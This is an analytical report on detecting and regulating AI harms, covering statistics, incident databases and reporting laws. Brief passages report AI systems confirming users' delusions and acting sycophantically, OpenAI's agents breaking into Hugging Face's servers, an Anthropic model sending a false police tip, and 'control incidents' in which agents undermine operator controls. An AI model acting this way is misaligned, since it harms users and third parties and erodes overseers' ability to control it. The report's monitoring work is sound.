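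Sharma and colleagues applied these methods to 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 to study how Claude might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the potential for distortion in the rest from "none" to "severe". The most common severe problem was a potential to distort the user's beliefs, as when Claude confirmed a delusion. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300). Moderate or severe potential for any kind of distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use. The overall rate would therefore fall if software development's share of use grew, even if conversations on each topic stayed as risky as before.

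Sharma and colleagues distinguish potential harm from actual harm. They compare the potential to a patient's reliance on a doctor, which creates an opportunity for harm but usually does none. If Claude writes a break-up message and the user replies "perfect", we can't tell from the text whether sending it went against what the user cares about. They counted a distortion as actual only when the conversation contained some sign of it, such as regret or an action based on a false belief. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%, and they think these figures are probably underestimates. The figures also don't measure how many of these users would have believed or done the same things without Claude.

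Sharma and colleagues found that moderate and severe cases became more common in user-rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released two new models. They couldn't tell whether the new models caused the rise or different people had begun to leave ratings. Keeping a random group of users on the old model could have distinguished these explanations. But to detect a 10% rise in the 0.076% rate, each group would need about 2.2 million conversations, each from a different user, which is more than the whole study examined.

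### Consent, spillover and life outside the product

Critics can object that people who accept a product's terms of service haven't agreed to an experiment on their mental health. The participants in the trials above gave consent, but users in a canary test usually don't know they are in one. However, releasing the new version to everyone exposes far more people to the same risk and leaves nobody to compare them with. That is a convincing argument for testing an ordinary update this way, provided the team stops the test as soon as the evidence is clear. The argument is much weaker when the new version fixes a known danger, since a holdback would knowingly leave some users exposed. In that case, the developer could release the fix to users in random order over a few days, which allows a brief comparison and soon protects everyone.

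Phang and colleagues partly protected users' privacy by using software that recorded only categories, so nobody read the conversations, but they linked the results to individual accounts and survey answers. A simple comparison of versions doesn't need those links, because it uses only the number of affected users in each group.

Another objection is that users influence one another. A teenager with the new version may show its answers to friends who have the old one, which makes the groups more alike and can hide a harm. Lindon and Kallus's method assumes this doesn't happen. A developer can reduce the problem by assigning whole schools or towns to one version, but people in the same place resemble each other, so each adds less information. If $m$ people share a place and their outcomes have a correlation of $c$, the required sample grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)c$. With 500 users per school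 and a correlation of only 0.01, it grows sixfold, from about a million users per group to more than six million.

The most serious limitation is that loneliness, lost friendships and hospital visits happen outside the product. A developer can track an early proxy, such as signs of dependence in users' conversations, or survey people directly. Surveys work well for common problems, since a simple comparison needs only about 1,600 replies per group to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations in loneliness. They work badly for rare crises and for people who have stopped replying. If the new version drives distressed users away, its remaining users may look healthier than those on the old version, so the developer has to follow everyone it originally assigned to either version, including people who no longer use the product.

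## Reading incident counts across the industry

A developer can compare versions of its own product, but a regulator or an insurer may want to know whether a kind of harm is growing across all companies. Outsiders mostly have to rely on counts of incidents that reached the news. Some researchers who work with these counts argue that a rise should not automatically trigger an alarm. They want experts to read the reported cases and estimate how much people use the systems involved.

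Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass to be counted. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, record it, and tell someone who will publish it. A database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. If half of all cases pass each filter, only 1.6% reach the database. If journalists then become more interested in AI and 75% of cases pass the fourth filter, reaching someone who will publish them, the count rises by half even if the amount of harm stays the same. A chatbot's shocking reply to an American user passes these filters easily. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country may never appear in any database.

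### How two databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers, who mostly send in news articles. Its editors check the submissions and group those about the same event. When Mengesha and colleagues examined it in 2026, it listed 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named people. The incident count therefore depends partly on how much time a few volunteers have to contribute.

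The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software instead. It takes clusters of articles from a news service, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and irrelevant stories. It listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The software processes four days of news at a time, so it may count the same event again when a later article appears. A lawsuit over a single suicide can produce articles for years. The monitor also picks up stories about trends rather than particular events.

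Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it.

| What they counted | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor: matching entries | 8 | 77 |
| OECD monitor: individual cases, without duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 |
| AI Incident Database: matching entries | 2 | 12 |
| AI Incident Database: estimated number of harms | 2 | 10,014–110,025 |

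Depending on the row, the problem grew threefold, sixfold, tenfold or at least five-thousandfold. The last figure is so large because a language model estimated how many harms each entry represented, and one entry was OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. An automatic alarm based on any of these rows would mostly reflect the counting method.

### Press reports against mandatory crash reports

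Health agencies face a similar problem in an epidemic, when they must act on case counts they can't fully trust. They often declare a phase, such as acceleration or decline, instead of relying on an exact count. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues propose doing the same for AI. Their six phases are no evidenced occurrence, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, endemic and unmitigated, endemic and mitigated, and rare and mitigated. A harm in rapid expansion would get an immediate investigation, while a rare one might only need watching.

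They first tried to assign the phases by calculation:

1. Adjust recent counts for incidents that have happened but that nobody has reported yet.
2. Divide the counts by a measure of exposure, such as miles driven.
3. Remove the estimated effect of publicity, using data such as Google searches for the topic.
4. Express each month's result as a number of standard deviations above or below the average, and calculate its slope over three months.
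5. Assign a phase by rule. For example, any month with incidents and a slope above 0.05 is in rapid expansion, however low its level.

Abraham and colleagues used data on autonomous vehicles to check their results. California requires companies that test these vehicles to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. The researchers took 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated between July 2014 and February 2025, and compared the later ones with the state's collision reports.

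The two series had little in common. Their monthly counts had a correlation of 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Shifting the press series by two months raised this only to 0.199, so slow reporting doesn't explain the mismatch. The calculation assigned the same phase to both series in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

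$$\kappa = \frac{0.153-0.097}{1-0.097} = 0.062.$$

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

The paper gives the overlap as 85 months, from January 2019 to February 2025, but those dates span only 74. The percentages fit 85 months, so the stated start date may be wrong. The discrepancy makes little difference to the correlation, whose 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to just over 0.3 with either number of months. The effect on kappa is harder to judge without knowing which months the researchers compared.

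The low agreement is also partly due to how the rule labels months without incidents. The AI Incident Database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, so the rule assigned them "no evidenced occurrence". The state's records never received that label, so the two series could not agree in those months. In the other 39 months, they agreed 13 times, or 33%, against roughly 21% expected by chance. That is still weak, but the overall kappa understates how well the press record matches the state's records in months when it contains incidents.

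Small numbers limit the correlation too. Suppose collisions average nine a month with a standard deviation of five, and newspapers cover a random 8% of them. The correlation would be only about 0.44, even though the coverage was unbiased. In practice, newspapers report injuries and ignore scraped bumpers, so a press count could follow serious crashes fairly well and still match total collisions badly. The comparison shows that press reports can't replace a count of all collisions, but it doesn't measure how well they track serious crashes.

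The best evidence against automatic triggers comes from Cruise, which suspended its robotaxis in October 2023 after one dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in the state's records fell from six to eight a month to almost none. But in the press record, the average number of incidents across the industry rose slightly in the six months after the suspension because journalists were writing about it, so a trigger based on press reports would have reacted in the wrong direction.

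Abraham and colleagues conclude that human judgement has to make up for what the calculation misses. But when they ran PELT, a standard program for finding sudden changes in a series, on Cruise's mandatory reports, it found the drop. This suggests that automatic methods can work when the data are good.

Abraham and colleagues' case for measuring incidents against miles driven is weaker than it sounds. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the database had 39 incidents and the companies reported 23.4 million autonomous miles, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. The rate seemed to fall over time, and they infer that growth in driving, rather than rising danger, explains the incidents. But the fall could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27), and some of the incidents happened outside California, where all the miles were driven.

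### The panel that nobody convened

Abraham and colleagues then ask whether people who know the industry could assign the phases better from press reports alone. In their own worked example, they leave out Tesla, whose cars had human supervision, and read the remaining reports for changes in how many vehicles were on the road. They pick out Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's expansion by June 2022 and Cruise's exit in October 2023. They say these events identify the period of greatest risk in the state's records.

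According to the paper's abstract, the case study shows what an informed panel of experts can do, but there was no panel, and the people who made the judgements had also designed the study and analysed the records used to check it. The match is also loose, since the nearest changes PELT detected in the state's records were in December 2021 and August 2023, six months before Cruise's expansion and two months before its exit.

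Abraham and colleagues also assume that companies seldom make their cars more dangerous, so more incidents must mean more miles. They acknowledge that this identifies changes in deployment rather than in risk. But a safety monitor is supposed to detect increases in risk. If a bad software update caused extra crashes, an expert who relied on this assumption would attribute them to more driving.

A fair test would give several experts the press reports for a place they don't know well, ask each to assign phases independently, and compare their answers with official records. If their kappa were well above 0.062, the case for a panel would be much stronger. Even then, a panel that meets every few months would be too slow to raise alarms and more useful for interpreting them.

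There is demand for such judgements. In 2026, a post on the AI Incident Database's blog said that deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later, a *Guardian* headline attributed a similar claim to a study.

### When deepfakes became a lasting problem

No state agency counts deepfakes, the fake images, video and audio that imitate real people, so Abraham and colleagues had no official record to check their second case study against. They used 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025 and measured exposure by the popularity of eight face-swapping and similar programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They counted the stars that users gave each program, halving each star's weight every 24 months.

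They then fitted a curve for the expected number of incidents in month $t$:

$$\ln\mu_t = a + b_1t + b_2t^2 + b_3m_t + \ln E_t,$$

where $m_t$ is Google searches for "deepfake" and $E_t$ is the exposure measure. Their risk score is $\ln(y_t/\mu_t)$, which is positive when the actual count $y_t$ is higher than expected. PELT found a lasting rise in this score in March 2022. The paper says this coincided with the mainstream release of two programs, Roop and FaceFusion.

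Roop and FaceFusion both came out more than a year after the rise they are supposed to explain. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates Roop's public repository to 28 May 2023 and FaceFusion's to 17 August 2023. *Generating and Detecting Various Types of Fake Image and Audio Content* (2025), a review of deepfake tools, gives slightly later release dates of 25 June and 20 August.

The date of the rise also depends on the settings, as the paper's own checks show.

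| Analysis | Start of the main rise |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, three periods | March 2022 |
| Five periods instead of three | January 2023 |
| Stars lose half their value in 6 or 12 months | February 2022 |
| Stars lose half their value in 24 months | September 2021 |

The last row uses the same 24 months and the same PELT setting as the main analysis, so the two dates should match. Abraham and colleagues are right that every version finds a shift from a low period to a higher one. But the dates are too far apart (16 months) to link the shift to a particular program or law.

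The dates are hard to interpret because the curve already includes a trend over time, so the score measures departures from smooth growth rather than the level of harm. If deepfake fraud grew exactly along the curve, the score would stay at zero.

The exposure measure has an even larger effect. From February to September 2025, the database recorded 13.2 incidents a month, more than in any earlier period. The five-period analysis labels those months "rare and mitigated" because the programs had gained so many stars. Programmers give stars to programs they like, so stars are a poor measure of how many people use a program to commit fraud. The researchers leave open whether the risk returned to normal or stars grew faster than incidents.

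The paper also reports that a TikTok policy of August 2020 reduced the risk, with a p-value of 0.002. The comparison covers the three months before the policy and the three months after, when the database recorded about 0.3 incidents a month. Each period would therefore contain only about one incident, so one or two news articles could create or remove the effect.

Reports of deepfakes clearly increased. The database recorded fewer than one deepfake incident a month before 2023 and 6.7 a month from January 2023 to January 2025. We can't tell from these raw counts how much of the increase came from more fraud per user, more users or more interest from journalists.

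### Estimating harm and use separately

Mengesha and colleagues start by defining exactly what they want to count. They specify who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts as harm, and over what period. They then estimate the total harm $H$ and the exposure $E$ in two successive periods and compare the change in harm with the change in exposure:

$$\frac{H_2/H_1}{E_2/E_1}.$$

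A result below 1 means that each use has become less harmful. Combining this with the change in use gives four categories.

| | Use is growing | Use is shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| **Each use is more harmful** | Escalating: act urgently | Concentrating: protect those still affected |
| **Each use is less harmful** | Mitigating: keep monitoring | Receding: continue as before |

The framework ranks the evidence for each estimate, with direct measurements first, then estimates pieced together from partial sources, then expert opinion. If experts can't agree or their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the framework classes the estimate as "unclassifiable". The framework paper shares three authors with the public-health paper, so the papers' agreement about raw counts isn't independent support.

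Their main example covers US conversations in which users sought help with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimate that these conversations grew from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while those in which the chatbot encouraged the user, or failed to discourage them, grew from 2.4 million to 4 million. Harm per conversation therefore fell by 44%, which puts the example in the "mitigating" category. After allowing for uncertainty, they give that category a probability of 59%, with 32% for "unclassifiable" and 10% for "escalating". The "mitigating" label can sound too reassuring, since total harm still rose by two-thirds.

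Both estimates depend heavily on OpenAI's data. The researchers multiplied the number of relevant conversations by the share of bad replies, so the change in harm per use is just the change in that share. It fell from 60% to 33% in OpenAI's tests of its own models on difficult conversations, and the researchers applied these figures to every company's chatbots. If ChatGPT had 60% of the conversations in 2025 and the other companies' chatbots had not improved, the overall share of bad replies would still have fallen, to 44%, but total harm would have more than doubled, to 5.3 million conversations.

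OpenAI didn't have to publish these figures. Google, whose Gemini was the second most used chatbot, had published nothing comparable by May 2026. Cyberattacks and deepfake scams were both labelled "unclassifiable", partly because attackers don't reveal how often they try and fail.

The method compares whole years, so it is too slow to catch a bad update. A five-day episode like OpenAI's sycophantic release could go unnoticed in the annual total. Mengesha and colleagues also say it won't find new kinds of harm, because someone has to define the harm first. It can still stop a regulator from mistaking growth in AI use for an increase in danger. In a survey by the same researchers, 95% of 44 AI risk professionals said they would use other people's results if the methods were sound.

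### What companies have to report

Incident-reporting laws could supply the missing data, but most of them cover only severe events. The table includes California's rule for autonomous vehicles as a comparison.

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline | Recipient | Minor harms or amount of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National authorities | No |
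| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | EU AI Office | No |
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen or altered models or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority for the 24-hour reports | No |
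| New York, RAISE Act (from the start of 2027) | Same as California | 72 hours | The state | No |
| White House process (still in development) | Incidents involving a company's models | Immediately | Federal officials | Not yet decided |
| California, autonomous vehicles in testing | Every collision | 10 days | Department of Motor Vehicles | Both, with mileage every year |

The definitions and deadlines for the EU and California come mainly from Sidhu and colleagues. The 72-hour limit in New York comes from *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), which adds that Illinois will have the same limit and essentially the same definition from the start of 2027. None of the general AI laws in the table requires a report when minor harms become more common. The main reporting forms cover the timeline, the system, the cause and the impact, according to Sidhu and colleagues, who mention no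 question about how much people use the system.

In the assistant example, hospitalizations linked to bad medication advice rose from two reports a week to four. Under the EU rules, each case might count as a serious incident if the company accepted that its model had contributed, but the doubling itself would not count as one. Under California's law, the company would probably have nothing to report, since ordinary bad advice is neither a catastrophic risk nor a loss of control.

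EU law requires some companies to collect and analyse data after release, but Mengesha and colleagues say it doesn't specify how. Companies send incident reports to different bodies, which have no duty to combine or publish them. The California and New York laws don't require publication either, and they apply to only a handful of developers. They usually wouldn't cover a company that builds a companion app on someone else's model.

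The White House process is the least settled. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the White House AI task force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, then assigned an official to design a way to do so. Fischer and Presta note that no federal law clearly requires such reports. Also in October, three federal agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) published voluntary guidance on incidents during training and testing. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and compromises its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The guidance also covers near misses and gives companies channels for sharing information about both with the agencies.

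#### Where the Hugging Face break-in fell

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, but no one died or was injured. California officials said the break-in didn't meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta say it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the break-in. The EU law's definition of a serious incident arguably doesn't cover it, while nonbinding Commission guidance says serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. Under later US federal guidance, the break-in would almost certainly count as a control incident, but reporting it would be voluntary.

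*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state senator Scott Wiener considers this gap a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the break-in it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### Whether the duties should be wider

GovAI wants companies to report near misses as well as incidents, including those in training, testing and internal use. It also calls for independent investigations of the most serious cases and rules on which data developers must keep. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts near misses as incidents and describes how reports can reveal new risks, test safety measures and help insurers set prices.

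Counting near misses would also make a statistical alarm much faster. In the assistant example, a test needed about 16 reports after the rate doubled. If an industry has two serious incidents a year and the rate doubles to four, 16 reports take four years to arrive. If it also has 100 near misses for every serious incident, 16 near-miss reports arrive in about two weeks. This calculation assumes that near misses and serious incidents rise together, which nobody has shown for AI.

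Another argument for wider reporting duties is that some harms look insignificant one at a time but become severe in total. Sidhu and colleagues cite researchers who want companies to report every incident for this reason. Abraham and colleagues propose extending the EU's reporting duty to all types of incident, with deadlines from 24 hours for the worst to 15 days for the mildest.

The main practical objection is the extra work for the companies that write the reports and the officials who read them. Collecting enough detail to explain an incident may also mean keeping users' conversations, which puts their privacy at risk.

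Hoefer points out that a candid report could help someone suing or prosecuting the company, since it may describe what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Managers who expect this have a reason to write as little as possible, or not to look too hard for incidents. GovAI proposes trying out safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection for reporting early and honestly. But overly broad protection could make it harder for people who were harmed to get compensation.

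Shorter reporting deadlines wouldn't help a company that doesn't know about an incident. Hoefer describes how one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic discovered it in late September and told the police in early October. Most of the delay came before the discovery, so a 72-hour deadline starting then would have saved a few days at most.

Wider reporting duties would also raise the counts at first, because companies would report a larger share of incidents. Analysts would have to start a new baseline, and politicians might conclude from the increase that the law had failed.

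Existing duties to report incidents may also disappear. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, was drafted to override those duties in California, New York and Illinois, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

For minor harms, regulators could ask for totals instead of individual reports. Each quarter, a large developer could submit the number of complaints in each category, the number of conversations its classifiers flagged, and the total number of conversations. Officials wouldn't need to read thousands of case files, and the totals would reveal less about any one failure than a candid incident report. The figures would still depend on each company's classifiers and complaint forms, so companies would have to report changes to those too. California already gets comparable information about autonomous vehicles, and a simple program could detect from those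 records when Cruise stopped driving.

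## Outcomes that arrive late, are revised, or are changed by the response

Even if every company reported complete totals, a monitoring team would receive them late, and some would later change. Researchers disagree over whether a team should wait for confirmed harm or act earlier on proxy signals.

### Reports that are still on their way

In the assistant example, an update raises reports of a serious harm from two a week to four. Suppose that reports arrive an average of eight weeks after the harm, and that the lags follow an exponential distribution, with many short lags and a few very long ones. After $T$ weeks, the expected number of extra reports in hand is

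$$2\left[T - 8\left(1-e^{-T/8}\right)\right].$$

After four weeks, the doubling would have added 1.7 reports, compared with 8 if reports arrived at once. The developer would receive about 9.7 reports in a period that normally brings 8, and ordinary variation easily hides that difference. A rule that raises an alarm at six reports in a week takes 4.7 weeks on average to detect the doubling when reports arrive at once, and almost 11 weeks with this lag. If 6% of the people harmed report it, about 200 more people are harmed during the added delay.

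Sorting the reports by the date of the harm helps show that the rate has doubled. By the end of the fourth week, 21% of the reports about harm in those four weeks will have arrived. That is 3.4 reports on average, compared with 1.7 at the old rate, so the count also doubles, although both numbers are very small.

*Nowcasting* turns such a partial count into an estimate of the final one. *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* (Johnson, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version, in which health officials divide the cases reported so far by the share that has usually arrived by then. If they have 4 cases and 40% normally arrive that quickly, they should expect 10 in the end. The share comes from a table with a row for each date of illness and a column for each length of delay. The older rows are complete, so they show how much each further week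 of waiting usually adds. To measure the uncertainty, officials make the same estimate for past dates and compare it with what eventually arrived.

Without a correction for reporting delays, the most recent counts always seem to be falling. German figures on COVID-19 hospital admissions sometimes took months to settle. Johnson and colleagues found that their correction improved on the raw counts in every case they tried.

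Nowcasting can't supply the missing reports, though. Dividing 3.4 by 0.21 gives the correct 16, but with so few reports, chance would typically put the estimate anywhere between 7 and 25. That range includes the 8 the developer would expect if nothing had changed.

The method also assumes that the pattern of lags stays constant. *Joint Bayesian Nowcasting of Severe Acute Respiratory Illness*, a study of Brazilian data, notes that delays can vary over time and between places as reporting efficiency and resources change. The table shows how a change in the lag would affect the estimate for the assistant's first four weeks.

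| What happens at the update | True final count | Average lag | Nowcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 8 weeks | 8 |
| A news story makes people report sooner | 8 | 4 weeks | 14 |
| Harm doubles and the report button becomes harder to find | 16 | 16 weeks | 9 |

In the last row, a longer lag almost completely hides a doubling of harm. The developer can't detect the mistake from recent reports alone, because more harm and faster reporting both increase the number of early reports. The developer can tell which happened only once the slower reports have had time to arrive.

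A randomized comparison of two versions avoids the problem if both groups report equally quickly, because the lag affects both counts alike. Lindon and Kallus tried their method on a real software release in which half the devices got the new version. They counted the devices that ran out of memory, an error that can appear within minutes or only after hours of use. The test detected a rise in these errors on the new version almost immediately. It had the advantage of many devices and a lag of hours instead of weeks.

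### Records that change after the test

After a test has used the data, a hospital may correct a diagnosis, or a developer may discover that two complaints describe the same event. Sequential tests usually assume that such changes won't happen. Silva and Maro call this the anchoring assumption and show how easily it fails. In their two-look vaccine example, an alarm at the first look required all four cases to fall in the 28 days after vaccination. If someone later finds that one case belongs to the comparison period, only three of the four cases support the alarm. A rule that required only three would have an 11% chance of a false alarm, more than twice the 5% limit for the whole study.

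Some teams freeze the data at each look, even when they know it is wrong. Others restart the test as though they had used none of their false-alarm limit. Silva and Maro instead propose *robust alpha spending*. The team sets in advance an allowance for the number of events it may have counted wrongly, and chooses thresholds that keep to the false-alarm limit even if the errors use up the whole allowance. If the only errors are cases assigned to the wrong group, each threshold rises by the allowance. A test that needed 16 of the first 20 cases to be in the exposed group would need 18 with an allowance of two.

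The table gives their simulation results for a comparison with a known expected rate, the case closest to the assistant example. The limit on false alarms is 5%, and the last column shows the average number of events the test needs to detect a doubling.

| Wrong events allowed for | Wrong events present | False alarms | Events needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.8% | 16.1 |
| 0 | 2 | 11.9% | 13.1 |
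| 2 | 0 | 1.8% | 21.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 5.2% | 16.6 |

If the records are clean, the allowance means waiting for about five more events, which takes a little over a week at four reports a week. Power falls from 96% to 93%, even though the protected test may run longer. The increase in events is larger for comparisons between two groups, which need an average of 70 instead of 53.

They also applied the method to real data on a product that was already known to cause the harm. At the first look, 16 of 20 events were in the treated group, exactly enough for an ordinary alarm. An allowance of one raised the threshold to 17, so the robust test raised no alarm at that look, which postponed a correct alarm. When the researchers extracted the same data again some months later, one event had disappeared from the comparison group, which made the evidence of harm slightly stronger.

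An e-process needs the same kind of protection. In the simple bet on a doubling of the assistant's reports, each report doubles the gambler's money. If two of the reports behind a 20-dollar alarm were duplicates, the gambler should have had only 5 dollars. Raising the threshold to 80 dollars restores the 5% limit as long as no more than two reports are wrong at any time, but this delays the alarm by almost two weeks.

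The allowance is hard to choose. Silva and Maro suggest extracting the same test data at every refresh and measuring how much it changes. In one of their simulated studies, nine of 120 cases ended up in the wrong group, but the errors went in both directions and left a net error of one. Removing duplicate complaints can only lower the count, so those errors don't cancel out. If the developer eventually removes 10% of its reports, it will use up an allowance of two after about 20 reports. The developer would do better to save a copy of the data every week and compare counts of the same age, such as this month's uncleaned reports with last month's before anyone cleaned them.

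### What a test may use before the outcome arrives

An e-process can handle late outcomes if the team fixes each bet before seeing the outcome, a rule that Sokolova and Sokolov (2026) explain in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*. The team may use anything it already has, including a classifier's flags or the user's age, to decide how much to bet on a pending case, but it may not change the bet afterwards or enter a guess as though it were the outcome.

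They suggest using predictions of late outcomes to choose better bets, but only sketch how this would work. Lindon and Kallus prove that their own method leaves little room for predictions. If the method adds a prediction for a user before that user's outcome is due, the bets behind its guarantee are no longer fair. The prediction would have to start counting at the exact moment the outcome would occur, and nobody can observe that moment for the version a user didn't get. For now, their method uses only outcomes that have arrived.

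The order in which outcomes arrive can also cause a false alarm. Suppose a team follows up a sample of users and normally finds harm in 10% of cases. It can confirm harm within a week, but it declares a case harmless only after 12 weeks without harm. For the first 12 weeks, every verdict it receives is "harmful". If each verdict doubles the gambler's money, the test raises an alarm after five cases even though the harm rate is still 10%. To avoid this, the team has to either wait until every case from a given week has been followed for 12 weeks, or count the harm so far among everyone it enrolled.

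Late outcomes also arrive irregularly, which makes it hard to schedule analyses in advance. E-processes suit this situation because they allow an analysis at any time. When a fixed schedule is possible, this flexibility reduces power. In Sokolova and Sokolov's simulated trial with 20 planned analyses, the e-process detected a real effect in 72% of runs, compared with 86% for a conventional design. Under continuous monitoring, the e-process had higher power.

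No choice of test can make up for a long wait for outcomes. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated the decline of a mental-health classifier and monitored its precision, the share of its positive predictions that were right. With immediate outcomes, the monitor raised an alarm soon after the decline began. With delays of months to years, which are realistic for mental health, it raised none before the simulation ended. Checks on the classifier's 22 inputs needed no outcomes, but they gave sporadic alerts from the start, unrelated to how far the classifier had declined.

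*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks inputs up to the present but measures accuracy only up to the last case with a known outcome. Its software prevents any accuracy figure from using a case whose outcome is still missing. A dashboard could usefully separate input checks from accuracy measures in the same way, because an accuracy of 95% "today" may describe a version that the developer replaced two months ago.

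### How a proxy can improve while harm gets worse

The argument for proxies is that a team can't wait for the actual outcomes. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, finds that monitoring depends heavily on proxies, and that they are better at showing that something has changed than whether the change is harmful. Only two of its sources monitored the relationship between inputs and correct outcomes, which can change while the inputs stay the same. For example, if doctors lower the safe dose of a drug, users will ask an assistant the same questions, but its old answers will now be dangerous.

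*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) tested three kinds of proxy on about 590,000 online purchases, 3.5% of them fraudulent. The proxies tracked the fraud model's inputs, scores and uncertainty. Solozobov trained the model on the first 30 days of data, then introduced artificial changes into the next five 30-day periods. The last column gives the model's F1 score, which combines the share of frauds it caught with the share of flagged purchases that were fraudulent.

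| Artificial change | Periods in which the proxies reacted | F1 in the last period |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.142 |
| Inputs only | 5 of 5 | 0.123 |
| Inputs and outcomes | 5 of 5 | 0.041 |
| Outcomes only | 0 of 5 | 0.008 |

The proxies did not detect the most damaging change but responded strongly to the least damaging one. They had already responded in the first period with altered inputs, when the model's F1 score was practically the same as without the change (0.179 against 0.178).

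The size of these effects depends on an artificial setup. Solozobov changed the outcomes by relabelling real frauds as legitimate purchases, which is not how fraud evolves. He also counted a reaction whenever the proxies differed from their values on an unaltered copy of the same data, which a real team wouldn't have. But the zero in the last row doesn't depend on these choices, because a proxy calculated only from inputs and the model's scores can't change if both stay the same.

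Those proxies stayed flat, but a proxy can also move in the wrong direction. Suppose an assistant gives 2,500 dangerous answers about medication a week and a classifier catches 80% of them, or 2,000. An update doubles the dangerous answers to 5,000. It also makes the assistant's tone more careful, and the classifier, which was trained on blunter answers, now catches only 30%. Flags fall to 1,500 a week. A sequential test on the flags would correctly show strong evidence that they had fallen, even though dangerous answers had doubled. OpenAI's A/B test of its sycophantic model went wrong in a similar way.

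A developer can guard against this by having people check some of the conversations that the classifier didn't flag. If 100,000 conversations a week concern medication, the classifier misses 500 dangerous answers before the update and 3,500 after it. In a random sample of 300 unflagged conversations, reviewers would expect to find one or two dangerous answers before the update and about ten after it. That increase would be enough to expose the problem within a week, though the check would still measure dangerous advice rather than harm.

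### When acting on a prediction removes the evidence

A system can prevent the outcome it predicts. TREWS, a hospital alert system, estimates a patient's risk of septic shock under standard care. Doctors who see a high score are more likely to give antibiotics, and research has linked the system to fewer deaths. But if the antibiotics prevent the shock, the hospital can't tell whether the prediction was right. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) study how to monitor such a model in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*. They use *performativity* to mean that predictions alter the outcome they predict.

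Looking only at patients who didn't get the extra treatment can mislead, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Of 1,000 patients, the model correctly gives 200 a 40% risk and 800 a 5% risk. At first, doctors treat half of the high-risk group. Among the 900 untreated patients, 80 fall ill, or 8.9%. Later, doctors trust the model more and treat 90% of the high-risk group. Meanwhile, the model has gone out of date, and that group's true risk is now 60%. Only 20 high-risk patients remain untreated, of whom 12 fall ill, along with 40 of the low-risk patients. The rate among the untreated has fallen to 6.3%, even though the model has become worse.

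Feng and colleagues show that untreated patients can still give a valid test if the team compares patients with the same predicted risk. In the example, illness in the untreated high-risk group rises from 40% to 60%. One of two conditions has to hold:

- Among patients with the same prediction, and the same values of any other recorded factors the team includes, the choice of treatment has nothing to do with who would have fallen ill without it.
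- Doctors do choose on the basis of something unrecorded, such as how ill a patient looks, but the resulting bias stays the same over time.

Neither is certain in practice, since doctors' habits change as they gain experience with a model. There is also less data as their trust grows. With only 20 untreated high-risk patients, even a rise from 40% to 60% could be due to chance. An earlier version of the paper, *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022), also used simulations to study how too much trust in a model can delay detection of its decline.

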